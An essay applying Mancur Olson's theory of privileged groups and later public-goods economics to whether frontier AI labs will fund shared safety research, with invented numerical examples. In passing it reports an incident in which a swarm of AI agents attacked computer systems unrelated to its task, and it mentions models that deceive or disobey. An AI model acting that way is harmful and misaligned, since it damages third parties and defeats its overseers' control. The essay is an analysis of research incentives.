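# Olson's Privileged Groups and Whether Leading AI Labs Will Fund Shared Safety Research

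## Why a few large labs might pay for everyone's safety research

AI safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, finding out why they deceive or disobey, and building controls that still work when they do. Much of this research is useful to companies that did not pay for it. Economists generally expect businesses to spend too little on such work, because each business weighs only its own gain. The American economist Mancur Olson described an exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In what he called a privileged group, one member gains so much from a shared benefit that it will pay the whole cost.

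Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. If these labs form a privileged group, they should produce some research that protects all of them, even without a law or an industry body to bring it about. They may not produce enough of it.

Suppose a dairy farm and eleven houses share a private lane, and snow blocks it. If the milk tanker cannot get in, the farmer loses a day's milk. Losing the milk would be worse than spending a morning ploughing, so the farmer clears the lane, and the neighbours drive to work. The clear lane is a collective good, Olson's term for a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of a group once one member has it. The neighbours' easier journey is a spillover, a benefit to people who had no part in producing it. Neighbours who own shovels but stay indoors because they expect the farmer to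 clear the lane are free riding.

But the farmer clears a strip only wide enough for the tanker, and does so when the tanker is due, which may be after the neighbours need to leave. Clearing a wider strip at six in the morning might be worth more to the twelve households together than it would cost, but the farmer has no reason to do it. As a result, one household pays for all twelve, and they get less ploughing than they would jointly choose to buy.

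### The argument in four steps

For AI labs, the argument runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe caused by any one lab's system would do serious harm to every lab.
2. A few labs hold a large part of what the industry would lose.
3. Safety research makes such a catastrophe less likely.
4. So at least one lab gains more from the research than the research costs, and it will pay even if its rivals enjoy the results free.

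The first premise has some historical support. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points to the nuclear power industry, which created and funded a private regulator after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged trust in every operator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That he felt the need to give this advice suggests that not every lab already treats a rival's accident as its own.

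The premise also depends on the size of the disaster. A modest accident might send the responsible lab's customers to its competitors. The argument holds only if the disaster is large enough to bring down public trust, provoke severe regulation of the whole industry, or destroy the things every lab depends on.

The second premise depends on facts about market positions and company values. On the third, Amodei gives a practitioner's judgement that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks this was not true in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the return on safety research has risen as models have improved. However, his claim is about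 time as well as money, and a lab can fund research without slowing down.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost the largest lab $400 billion and all the labs together $1 trillion. A research programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. This reduces the largest lab's expected loss by $2 billion, so the lab benefits even if it pays for the whole programme. A second programme also costs $1 billion but lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points. It is worth $2 billion to the industry but only $0.8 billion to the largest lab, so the lab doesn't fund it. Both calculations exclude losses to everyone outside the industry.

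### Safety know-how and a lower risk

The third premise conflates safety know-how with a lower risk of catastrophe. A lab can keep a technique, test or finding secret, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits every lab and everyone else.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, classifies goods by whether an owner can exclude others and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. A stable climate is a public good because no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Academic journals are club goods because any number of people can read an article, but the publisher can restrict access. Secret safety know-how is also a club good, though Blomquist and colleagues expect it to leak. They think intellectual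 property rules may hold back an advance in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) for a time, but that it eventually influences practice across the field. They add that safe AI remains a public good even when states keep safety tools to themselves.

A lab that keeps a safety technique secret can use it to make its own models less dangerous, but its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. To protect itself against its rivals' accidents, the lab has to give the technique away, and a lab with an enormous stake has a selfish reason to do so.

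A large lab also has selfish reasons to keep its safety research private. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *On closed-door AI safety research*, lists several. A lab may want the reputation of being the only safe one, or a head start if the law tightens. It may also not want to give competitors a technique that makes models more useful as well as safer. The post cites interviews with people in the self-driving car industry who regarded safety knowledge as a proprietary competitive edge.

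One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* objected that customers reward only the prosaic kind of safety. A business buying an AI system cares whether it makes things up or deletes files, but has little reason to care how its choice of supplier affects the risk of human extinction, since all of humanity bears that risk whichever supplier it picks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The firm that stopped models from "hallucinating", or presenting fabrications as fact, would gain a substantial advantage, so competition should drive plenty of spending on preventing frequent accidents that annoy customers. The paper argues that this pressure does not extend to catastrophic risks, and that leading companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to investigate them. A big safety budget can therefore consist largely of product improvement,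 which ordinary competition explains without Olson's theory.

### Doing the research, publishing it, adopting it

A lab's spending on safety research lowers the risk for everyone only after three decisions. The lab must decide to do the research and then to publish it, and its rivals must decide to use it, which takes staff time and computing power and may delay a release. The four-step argument is mainly about the first decision.

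Leading labs say they favour publishing safety research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls on frontier labs to share safety research and what they learn about new risks. Labs also have a commercial interest in how their rivals' models behave. A client whose problem one model cannot solve will try a competitor's, but a client blackmailed by a model may stop using AI altogether, because such failures are rare and the competitor will struggle to prove that its own model would never do the same. The obstacles to publishing are often practical rather than strategic, since writing up results takes effort and findings can be hard to separate from product plans.

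Adoption is the weakest step, because one lab cannot oblige another to change its models, however much it spends. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can serve everybody, from "weakest link" problems, where the least careful participant determines the level of danger. Finding a new technique for making models robust is a best-shot problem, but getting the whole industry to follow safe practices looks much more like a weakest-link problem. If half of the hoped-for reduction in risk in the invented example depended on rivals who never adopt the technique, the first programme would cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a point instead of half a point. Its value to the largest lab would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, which is exactly what it costs.

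A lab can influence the others somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better for the company in the lead. Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he grants in the same passage that the commercial race to the bottom "is very real".

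### The opposite expectation

Much of the writing on AI companies starts from that race and predicts that they will invest too little in safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this case early in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They argue that in most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Those reasons are weaker in AI because customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, developers themselves have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm falls on third parties. Competition makes the problem worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its expected place by moving resources from safety to speed, and its rivals have reason to do the same. They may all finish in roughly the places they would have had anyway, but with more dangerous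 systems.

They set this out as a game between two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or does not. Write *a* for a company's payoff when both are responsible, *b* when it alone is, *c* when only the other is, and *d* when neither is. A company that puts probability *p* on the other being responsible will be responsible itself when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

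Five things favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), higher *a*, higher *b*, lower *c* and lower *d*. A lower *d* is called "shared downside", which includes the prospect of a common catastrophe.

The privileged group fits into the same notation. When *p* is zero, meaning that a lab expects nothing from its rival, the condition reduces to *b* > *d*, so the lab acts alone if it prefers that to joint neglect. If a careless rival can cause the catastrophe single-handed, however, that risk lowers both *b* and *d*, and the gap between them may stay small. And where a lab would act alone but would rather leave the job to someone else (*c* > *a*), it becomes less willing to act as it grows more confident that its rival will. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this in their footnotes, where they exempt such "anti-coordination" games from the rule that trust helps.

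Their conclusion applies only partly to shared safety research, because by responsible development they also mean testing systems, delaying releases and abandoning unsafe projects. Delay directly sets a lab back in the race, while research does so only to the extent that it uses people and computers that would otherwise have gone into speed. They also describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. It assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage and companies that care only about profit, and they do not find the assumption about profit plausible. They say little about the first premise of the privileged-group argument. When a failure also harms the company, the company has some reason to prevent it, though it may still give the failure too little weight. It may also discount the very worst outcomes, because its expected losses may be limited to what it can pay.

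The later statements are more general. Blomquist and colleagues reason that markets may under-provide AI safety because each company bears its own costs but cannot capture all of the benefits. They worry that calling safety a public good could make this worse, since a company that expects to have to share its advances has less reason to pay for them. They also apply Olson's exception to states rather than companies, suggesting that a great power might supply some safety for everyone while pursuing its own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that suit it. They caution that such unilateral moves may also contribute to a race.

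The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats underinvestment in safety as a market failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient reason to fund research that would reduce them. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the victim rather than the company. The privileged-group argument rests on nearly the opposite case, a disaster that ruins the developer too, so the passage is less persuasive about that case than about everyday harms. They also note that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, a problem that isn't limited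 to everyday harms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), citing "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

Spillovers can also occur along a supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several that compete to sell products based on it. The provider may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because it isn't fully paid for the surplus its safety work creates. The competing sellers generally invest more than that profit-maximising amount. The analysis is motivated by toxicity, misuse and misinformation, so applying it to catastrophic risks is again an analogy.

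### What would count as evidence

All of this is reasoning from incentives. As the snowy lane example showed, one lab can pay for the rest while labs still invest too little overall. Labs may therefore be underinvesting even if they publish a large programme of research, and a list of neglected projects would not rule out one lab paying for the rest.

The privileged-group argument would gain strong support if a leading lab paid for work on catastrophic risk that had little value for its products, gave the results to its rivals, and continued even when they contributed nothing. If the argument is right, labs with more to lose should also pay more than labs with less to lose. But labs could have other motives for this spending. If published safety work attracts researchers, as Amodei reports of Anthropic's responsible practices, then the lab is partly buying a benefit its rivals do not share.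 A lab could also spend the same money out of conviction. Evidence that labs paid for such work only when the law required it, or only as long as their rivals matched them, would count against the argument.

Underinvestment would show up differently in each of the three decisions. Research budgets would follow product value, useful findings would stay inside the company, and competitors would ignore published techniques. A lab that cut its own programme when a rival or a government began to fund the same work would be free riding in the strict sense. Showing that total spending is too small also requires identifying further research that no lab will fund and whose benefit to all the labs, or to the public, exceeds its cost. If extra spending would barely lower the risk, the labs are not underinvesting, however little they spend.

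## Olson's theory of groups with one large member

Most of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about why large groups fail. Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will do nothing for it unless somebody compels or separately rewards them, since each of them enjoys the collective good whether or not they helped pay for it. Political scientists and sociologists of the time had commonly assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson discussed small groups mainly as a contrast. To explain why they sometimes do better, Olson worked out how much of a collective good one member would buy for everybody, and when buying any would be worthwhile.

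### How much to buy, and whether to buy

One of Olson's examples is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. The collective good is the rebate on each dollar of assessed property, and every owner gets it. The owner of vast estates gets a larger share of the total savings than the owner of a cottage.

Write *T* for the amount of the collective good, *C* for its total cost, *V* for the total gain to the group and *F* for one member's share of that gain. If this member pays the whole cost, its net gain is *F·V* − *C*. It keeps buying as long as one more unit adds more to *F·V* than to *C*, and it stops where

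*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

In words, the member stops providing more of the good when its share of the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Olson saw the same rule in share tenancy, where a landlord and a tenant split the crop. A tenant who keeps half the crop but pays for all the fertiliser stops spreading it when another dollar's worth adds two dollars to the harvest. The landlord and tenant together would gain from spreading more.

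The stopping rule gives the amount the member would buy if it bought any. The purchase as a whole also has to pay for itself, which means that at this amount *F·V* must exceed *C*. Dividing both sides by *V* gives a break-even test:

*F* > *C*/*V*.

A member that gets 40 percent of the benefit would gain from paying for the good alone if the good costs less than 40 percent of what it is worth to the group. When at least one member would gain this way, Olson writes, there is a "presumption" that the group will get the good.

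A member can satisfy the stopping rule and still fail the break-even test, because the first unit of a collective good usually costs much more than later ones. A lobby, for example, has to hire staff and find an office before it wins anything. Even if later units are worth their price to a member, the total benefit might never cover that initial cost.

### Four labs and one buyer

In an invented example, four labs receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the benefit from shared safety research. Research that costs *T* is worth 20√*T* to the four labs together. The square root makes returns diminish, so four times as much research is worth only twice as much.

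The research is worth 40 percent of 20√*T*, or 8√*T*, to the largest lab. One more unit adds 4/√*T* to the lab's gain and costs 1, so the lab stops at 16 units, where the two are equal. The lab also passes the break-even test, because 16 units are worth 80 to the group and their cost is 20 percent of that, which is less than the lab's 40 percent share.

For the four labs together, one more unit adds 10/√*T*, which exceeds its cost of 1 until *T* reaches 100. At 16 units, another unit would bring them 2.5, but the largest lab would receive only 1 of that, so it has no reason to fund more. The group ends up with some shared research, but only 16 percent of the amount that would serve it best.

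Because the first units are the most valuable, 16 units still give the labs a combined net gain of 64, out of a maximum of 100. If the value of research rose with the logarithm of *T*, which flattens faster than the square root, the largest lab would buy 40 percent of the best amount instead of 16 percent. On either curve, the lab buys too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

The other labs don't make up the difference because whatever one member buys reaches the others automatically. Acting alone, they would buy 9, 4 and 1 units, but they already have the 16 that the largest lab buys. Another unit is worth only 0.75 to the second lab, and less to the two smaller ones. Olson considers the argument that four separate purchases would add up to the right total, since the four shares add up to the whole benefit, and rejects it for this reason.

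Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, make the same argument with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, to help explain who pays for NATO. If each country kept buying the defence it would have bought alone, both would value the last unit at less than its cost, and both would cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the two countries' total falls to the amount Big Atlantis would have bought alone. That total is more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

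By this reasoning, inequality helps a group. Ten equal labs, each with a tenth of the benefit, would fund only 1 unit in total, because the research is worth 2√*T* to each lab and none would gain from funding more. Their combined net gain would be 19, compared with 64 for the four unequal labs, although the research is worth the same in total to both groups. Olson therefore expected groups with one or two very interested members to come closer to the best amount than groups of the same size whose members are equal.

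### Why the largest member gets the worst deal

The largest lab pays the entire cost and gets 40 percent of the benefit. The table compares each lab's position under this arrangement with its position if the four labs bought 100 units and split the cost in proportion to their shares.

| Lab | Share of the benefit | Would buy alone | Gain from 16 units | Pays | Net gain | Net gain with 100 units and proportional payment |
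|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40% | 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Second | 30% | 9 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| Third | 20% | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Smallest | 10% | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| All four | 100% | | 80 | 16 | 64 | 100 |

The second lab nets 24 without paying anything, while the lab that pays nets 16. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that benefits and sacrifices were out of proportion. He also noted that income effects, the changes in demand as a member gets richer or poorer, would normally keep the largest member from carrying the whole burden.

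Olson and Zeckhauser use "largest" to mean the member that places the highest absolute value on the collective good, which need not be the lab with the most revenue or the most computers. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser (2015) gives the intuition that if two players are alike except that one is twice as big, the bigger one gets twice as much from each further unit of the good. A smaller company could still be the largest member if it cared more about the outcome, or if an accident would hurt it more.

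Olson doubted that the largest member could make the others pay. It can only threaten to buy less, and he thought this threat lacked credibility because the largest member would suffer more from the cut than a smaller one. It would lose more in benefits, but Olson's argument leaves out the money it would save. If the largest lab cut its purchase from 16 units to 9, its gain would fall from 32 to 24 and its bill would fall by 7, so it would be worse off by 1. The second lab would lose 6, and the other two would lose 6 between them. At least in this example, carrying out the threat would hurt the largest lab less than Olson suggested.

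His other, stronger reason is that a small member will never pay much, however well the large one bargains, because the good is not worth much to the small member. Bargaining may therefore take more effort than the large member's gains are worth. Zeckhauser adds that appeals to fairness work better when the large member asks for small sums.

Olson showed that a group will voluntarily reach its best amount only if members split the cost of each further unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit, because every member then wants to stop at the same point. The last column of the table shows such an arrangement. Every lab does better under it, but the largest lab's net gain rises by 24, which is two thirds of the total increase of 36. If the labs split the cost equally instead, each would pay 25, and the smallest would receive research worth only 20.

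This helps explain the suggestion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a mandate might raise the profits of frontier AI companies as well as public welfare. If those companies are all buying too little protection, a rule that makes them buy more can leave them richer as a group. Whether each company gains depends on how the rule divides the cost.

### When no lab will pay alone

So far the first unit of research has cost no more than the sixteenth. We now add a fixed cost of 20, perhaps for a secure computing facility and a team to run it, which someone must pay before the research produces anything.

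If the largest lab buys any research, the stopping rule still sets the amount at 16 units, since the fixed cost does not change the price of one more. But the total cost is now 36, and the research is worth only 32 to that lab. It fails the break-even test because the cost has risen to 45 percent of the group's gain and the lab's share is 40 percent. The lab therefore buys nothing, and neither does anyone else acting alone. A lab would need about 45 percent of the benefit to go ahead.

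The two largest labs could fund the research together. They hold 70 percent of the benefit, so they would stop buying at 49 units. These are worth 140 to the group and 98 to the pair, and cost 69 including the fixed part. The pair would be 29 better off and would supply three times as much research as the largest lab bought alone when there was no fixed cost.

Olson sorted groups by what their members can do in such circumstances.

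- A privileged group may get the good without any agreement or organisation, because one member gains enough to pay for it alone.
- In an intermediate group, nobody would pay alone, but members notice who contributes. They need at least a tacit agreement to get anything, and they may or may not reach one.
- In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Nobody contributes without a separate reward or penalty.

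The fixed cost makes the four labs an intermediate group instead of a privileged one, even though their number and shares stay the same. The number of leading labs therefore does not determine which kind of group they are. The kind of group also depends on the project, since a lab might voluntarily pay for a modest study but refuse to pay for a large facility that would benefit it more.

Members of an intermediate group can gain by sharing the cost of research, but their bargaining can fail. Any division in which the largest lab pays less than 56 and the second less than 42 would leave both better off than having no research. If they divide the cost in proportion to their shares, the largest pays about 39 and nets about 17. But the second and third labs could instead buy 25 units together, which would cost them 45 in total and be worth 50 to them. The largest lab would then get research worth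 40 and pay nothing, so it has a reason to wait for them to do this. The second lab can likewise hope that the largest and the third will pair up, and if all three wait, none of them gets anything.

An agreement may hold because each partner can see what would happen if it left. If the second lab withdrew and nobody took its place, the largest would stop too, and the second would lose research worth 42 to avoid paying about 30. This only works if labs can observe each other's contributions. Olson defined noticeability by the information that members actually have, so a group can increase it by publishing who paid what. He knew of no group that had done much to make individual efforts noticeable other than improve information.

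More members make agreement harder. With the same fixed cost, it would take five of the ten equal labs to fund the research, and five labs need more meetings than two and have more ways to divide the bill. Olson treated the expense of communicating, bargaining and running an organisation as a further cost that rises with the size of the group. This added cost can prevent a project that would otherwise have been worthwhile.

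Olson seems to have become more optimistic about how often small groups succeed. In 1965 he expected members of groups seeking most kinds of collective good to act independently much of the time, with little strategic bargaining. According to *Collective Action* (2008), his entry in the second edition of *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, small groups with enough time to bargain normally get what they want. Two large firms with a common interest, for example, have reason to keep negotiating until they reach the best result for both. In the four-lab example without the fixed cost, labs acting independently would get 16 units, while labs that bargained successfully would get 100.

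Latent groups have no such prospect and must rely on selective incentives, which reward contributors or penalise those who don't contribute. The dictionary entry describes unions that make membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations that collect dues from the rebates their members receive from farm cooperatives. Professional associations offer physicians and lawyers referrals, insurance and access to publications. Olson specified that, for the incentive to work, the reward or penalty must be worth more to a member than that member's share of the cost. Small groups can also use selective incentives. For example, a body funded by AI labs could publish its research freely but open its testing facility only to labs that paid their dues.

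### How a privileged group can fail

A group may go without a collective good even when one member would gain by paying for it alone. In a footnote, Olson imagines a group in which every member would gain enough to justify paying the full cost, but each refuses in the mistaken belief that another will pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all make this mistake permanently.

The four labs fit this description when there is no fixed cost, since even the smallest would buy 1 unit if it had no other source. Yet they are in little danger of failing. If the largest lab saw the second-largest buy 9 units, it would still want 16 in total, so it would buy the other 7 rather than stay out.

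The result changes if any lab that begins a research programme must first pay a start-up cost of 5. The largest lab would still fund a programme alone, for a net gain of 11, and so would the second, for a net gain of 4. But if the second lab moves first and buys 9 units, the largest gets research worth 24 for nothing. Adding 7 more units would cost it 12, including the start-up cost, and bring it only 8. So each lab would rather wait for the other, though either would pay if convinced that the other never would.

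Olson's confidence that the mistake would not be permanent is not very reassuring if the good is protection against a disaster, because the members may need the protection before they find out who will pay for it.

### Market rivals with a common interest

Olson distinguished two kinds of collective good to explain how firms that compete for customers, as AI labs do, can still have a common interest. An exclusive good brings a benefit of fixed size, so whatever a newcomer gains, existing members lose. His main example is a price above the competitive level. Only a limited number of units will sell at that price, so a firm that sells more leaves fewer sales for the others. An inclusive good expands to serve newcomers with little or no loss to existing members. Lower taxes on an industry are an inclusive good, because one company's tax cut does not reduce another's.

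The same firms can be either kind of group, depending on what they are seeking. Companies that want as few competitors as possible when they sell will recruit as much support as they can when they lobby for a tariff. Olson saw this ambivalence in labour unions, which appeal to working-class solidarity but also use apprenticeship rules to keep workers out of particular trades.

AI labs have a similar double relationship. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes them as private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share, and proposes that they collaborate on safety research. In Olson's terms, they are an exclusive group when they sell AI systems and an inclusive group when they seek protection from a catastrophe that would hurt them all.

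The stopping rule also applies to exclusive goods. A firm that restricts its output to hold up the price bears all the lost sales, while every competitor also gets the higher price. If a 1 percent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 percent, a firm acting alone has reason to cut its output only if it makes at least a quarter of the industry's sales, so smaller firms keep expanding.

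The two kinds of good differ in how much damage a non-participant can do. A firm outside a price-fixing agreement can keep increasing its sales at the higher price until it has taken most of the benefit. The agreement therefore usually needs every firm, and each can demand a large reward for joining. An inclusive good rarely needs everyone to contribute. Three labs can fund research and lose nothing when a fourth reads it without contributing. An agreement to delay new models looks more like price-fixing, since a lab that stays outside can take customers from those that wait. Olson's relatively hopeful account of inclusive goods therefore gives much more reason to expect cooperation on research than on restraint.

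### What a new lab does to the largest lab's purchase

Olson's general rule is that larger groups do worse, partly because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as others join. This suggests that fragmentation, an increase in the number of competing labs, would reduce the largest lab's spending, but only if it reduces that lab's own gain. The lab's share can also shrink because the group's total gain rises while its own gain stays the same, in which case its spending doesn't change.

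In the earlier example with no fixed cost, the largest lab buys 16 units. In one case, a fifth lab enters that takes no business from the others but would also suffer in a catastrophe, and the research is worth five sixths as much to it as to the largest lab. The group's total gain rises by a third, and the largest lab's share falls from 40 to 30 percent. The largest lab still buys 16 units because its own gain is still 8√*T*. The newcomer would have bought only about 11 units alone, so it buys none.

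In the other case, the fifth lab takes a quarter of the largest lab's stake, for instance by winning its customers, and the group's total gain does not change. The largest lab's share again falls from 40 to 30 percent. The research is worth only 6√*T* to it, so it buys 9 units.

Diluting the leader's share leaves its purchase at 16 units, while reducing its stake cuts the purchase to 9, even though its percentage share is the same in both cases. A reduced stake may also leave no obvious payer. In the second case, the original leader and the second lab both want 9 units. Whichever lab pays for them nets 9, and the other nets 18.

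Olson's formulas allow for this distinction. He notes in a footnote that he could have used only the individual's costs and benefits. He included the group's gain because he wanted to study the effect of group size. A falling *F* does not by itself show a weaker incentive, because *V* may have risen.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, illustrate the underlying point with two examples from university computing. In the first, members of a department buy terminals that everyone may use. A $500 terminal supplies a tenth of the machines a department of 10 needs but only a hundredth of what a department of 100 needs, so a self-interested member would buy one only if full access were worth more than $5,000 to them in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. In the second, Oliver and Marwell needed software whose licence covered the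 whole computer. They bought it for their own work and let everyone use it, because additional users made no difference to them.

Shared safety research is much more like the software, because its cost does not rise with the number of labs that read it. The lab that adopts a technique, not the funder, bears the cost of adopting it. An entrant that only reads the research gives the funder no reason to do less.

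New labs usually compete for customers as well as read the leader's safety research. Much of what a lab would lose in a catastrophe is future profit, which depends on market share, an exclusive good. A new competitor can therefore weaken the leader's reason to pay for safety research, even though its reading of that research does no harm. The size of this effect depends on where the competitor's customers come from. A lab that attracts people who had never used AI may leave the leader's stake intact, while one that undercuts the leader's prices will reduce it. Entry may also add another source of accidents, which Olson's model leaves out.

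### Everyone else who benefits

In another footnote, Olson considered an extreme version of harmless entry. A very small group enjoys a collective good so cheap that any member would pay for it alone. Then millions of people join, and the cost stays the same. One member still has reason to pay, so the group still gets a little of the good. But each newcomer raises the amount that would be best for the group, while the payer buys no more than before. Olson called the case logically conceivable but "surely empirically trivial", because he expected the goods that large groups want to cost too much for any one member.

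The case matters for published safety research because the rest of the world benefits without adding to the cost. Suppose the four labs hold a tenth of the world's benefit. The research is then worth 200√*T* to the world, and the best amount for everyone is 10,000 units. The largest lab, which has 4 percent of the world's benefit, still buys 16 units. If all four labs reached a perfect agreement, they would buy 100 units, or 1 percent of the best amount for everyone.

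## How later economists revised Olson's predictions

Part of Olson's theory has held up well. When contributions to a collective good simply add up, a keen member buys some of it, but the group gets less than it would jointly choose, and the shortfall grows with the number of members. His claim that larger groups get less of the good in total has held up less well, because it depends on what new members bring. One rich member is also not always enough to secure the good, especially when everyone's protection depends on the least careful member.

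The four-lab example relied on the convenient assumptions that a lab's wealth does not affect how much research it wants, that every unit of research costs the same, and that it does not matter which lab supplies it.

### Givers with limited budgets

In that example, the largest lab needed one fewer unit of research for each unit another lab bought. In 1986, the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian studied a more general case, in which givers divide a limited budget between themselves and a collective good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, restate the model and prove a version of its main result. A gift from someone else works like extra income because it supplies some of the good and frees up a giver's own money. Givers who want more of everything as they get richer spend part of this extra income on themselves and the rest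 on the good, so they cut their own gifts by less than the other person gave.

Suppose two labs each have 60 to divide between their own projects and shared safety research. Each wants to maximize its spending on its own projects multiplied by the total spent on shared research. Given the other lab's contribution, this product is highest when the two amounts are equal, so each lab keeps 40 and contributes 20, for a shared total of 40. If one lab raised its contribution by 10, the other would cut its own by 5.

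Now move 10 from one lab to the other, so that they have 70 and 50. The richer lab gives 30, the poorer gives 10, and the total is still 40. Faias and colleagues show that, in general, moving money among givers doesn't change the total, provided that each can still afford what it was spending on itself. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in their *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue on the 1986 paper, list some related surprising results. If a government taxes the givers a fixed sum and spends the money on the same good, they reduce their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Givers with the same preferences also end up with the same amount for themselves, whatever their incomes. The lab with 70 and the lab with 50 both keep 40, a harsher version of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

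The result changes once a lab stops giving. If the labs have 100 and 20, the poorer one gives nothing and the richer one gives 50. If one lab has all 120, it gives 60. Concentrating the money raises research funding from 40 to 60, because a lab that gives nothing would have spent the transferred money on itself, while the lab that gives puts half of each dollar it receives into research.

Concentration can even help the labs that lose money. Suppose the lab with 120 has three smaller rivals with 50 each, none of which funds any research. If each rival gives the large lab 1, the large lab has 123 and funds 61.5 units instead of 60. Each small lab gives up 1 and gains 1.5 units of research, which leaves it better off by the measure above. A small lab that did this alone would gain only half a unit, so the three would need an agreement.

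How far this applies to AI labs depends on what limits their spending. A company that cares only about profit and can borrow freely will fund any research that pays for itself, however much cash it has. When a rival contributes, it cuts its own spending by the same amount, as in the four-lab example. A lab that is short of researchers or computers is closer to having a fixed budget. The benefit of concentration also depends on the richer lab wanting the research as much as the poorer ones do. Moving money to a rich lab that cares little about safety would reduce the supply of research.

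In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that if people give to a public good only because they want it provided, the fraction who give shrinks to zero as the population grows. This is plainly untrue of charity, so he concluded that people must also give for other reasons. Labs may also have other reasons to fund shared safety research. For example, a lab that publishes to attract recruits will not stop just because a rival has published.

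### Whether larger groups supply less

Olson wrote that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good and are less likely to get any of it. Many readers took him to mean that larger groups also get less in total. The political scientist John Chamberlin disputed this in 1974. Esteban and Ray (2001) explain his distinction in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. If members respond to an extra unit from the others by cutting their own contributions by less than one unit, each newcomer adds more than the existing members cut, so the total rises even though everyone gives less.

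The table extends the example of labs that want their own spending to equal total shared research. In one version, each lab has its own budget of 60. In the other, the labs split a fixed total budget of 120 equally.

| Number of equal labs | Research if each brings 60 | Best amount for the group | Research if they divide 120 | Best amount for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
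| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | 20 | 60 |
| 11 | 55 | 330 | 10 | 60 |

When new labs bring their own money, the total supplied rises slowly towards 60, but the best amount keeps growing, so eleven labs supply only a sixth of it. In this case Chamberlin was right that larger groups supply more in total, and Olson was right that they fall further short of the best amount. When more labs split a fixed sum, both the total and the fraction of the best amount that they supply fall. A new lab that raises fresh capital and trains its own researchers resembles the first case, while one that hires away an established lab's staff and wins its customers is closer to the second.

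Olson's prediction also holds again if newcomers make the good slightly less useful to everyone else. Suppose every doubling in the number of labs made a given amount of research about 7 percent less useful to each lab, perhaps because its producers had less time to help any one lab apply it. Even if every lab brought its own 60, the useful amount of research would peak at nine labs and then decline.

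Esteban and Ray challenged Olson's prediction that larger groups are less effective in the case where it had seemed most secure, when members must divide what they win. They model groups that compete for a prize, such as rival lobbies, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of everyone's effort. Doubling a group halves each member's portion of the prize. If the cost of one more unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, each member works half as hard and the group's total effort stays the same. If the cost rises faster than that, members cut back by less than half and the larger group is more likely to win. The cost need not rise as steeply for the larger group to have this advantage when all members enjoy part of the prize in full.

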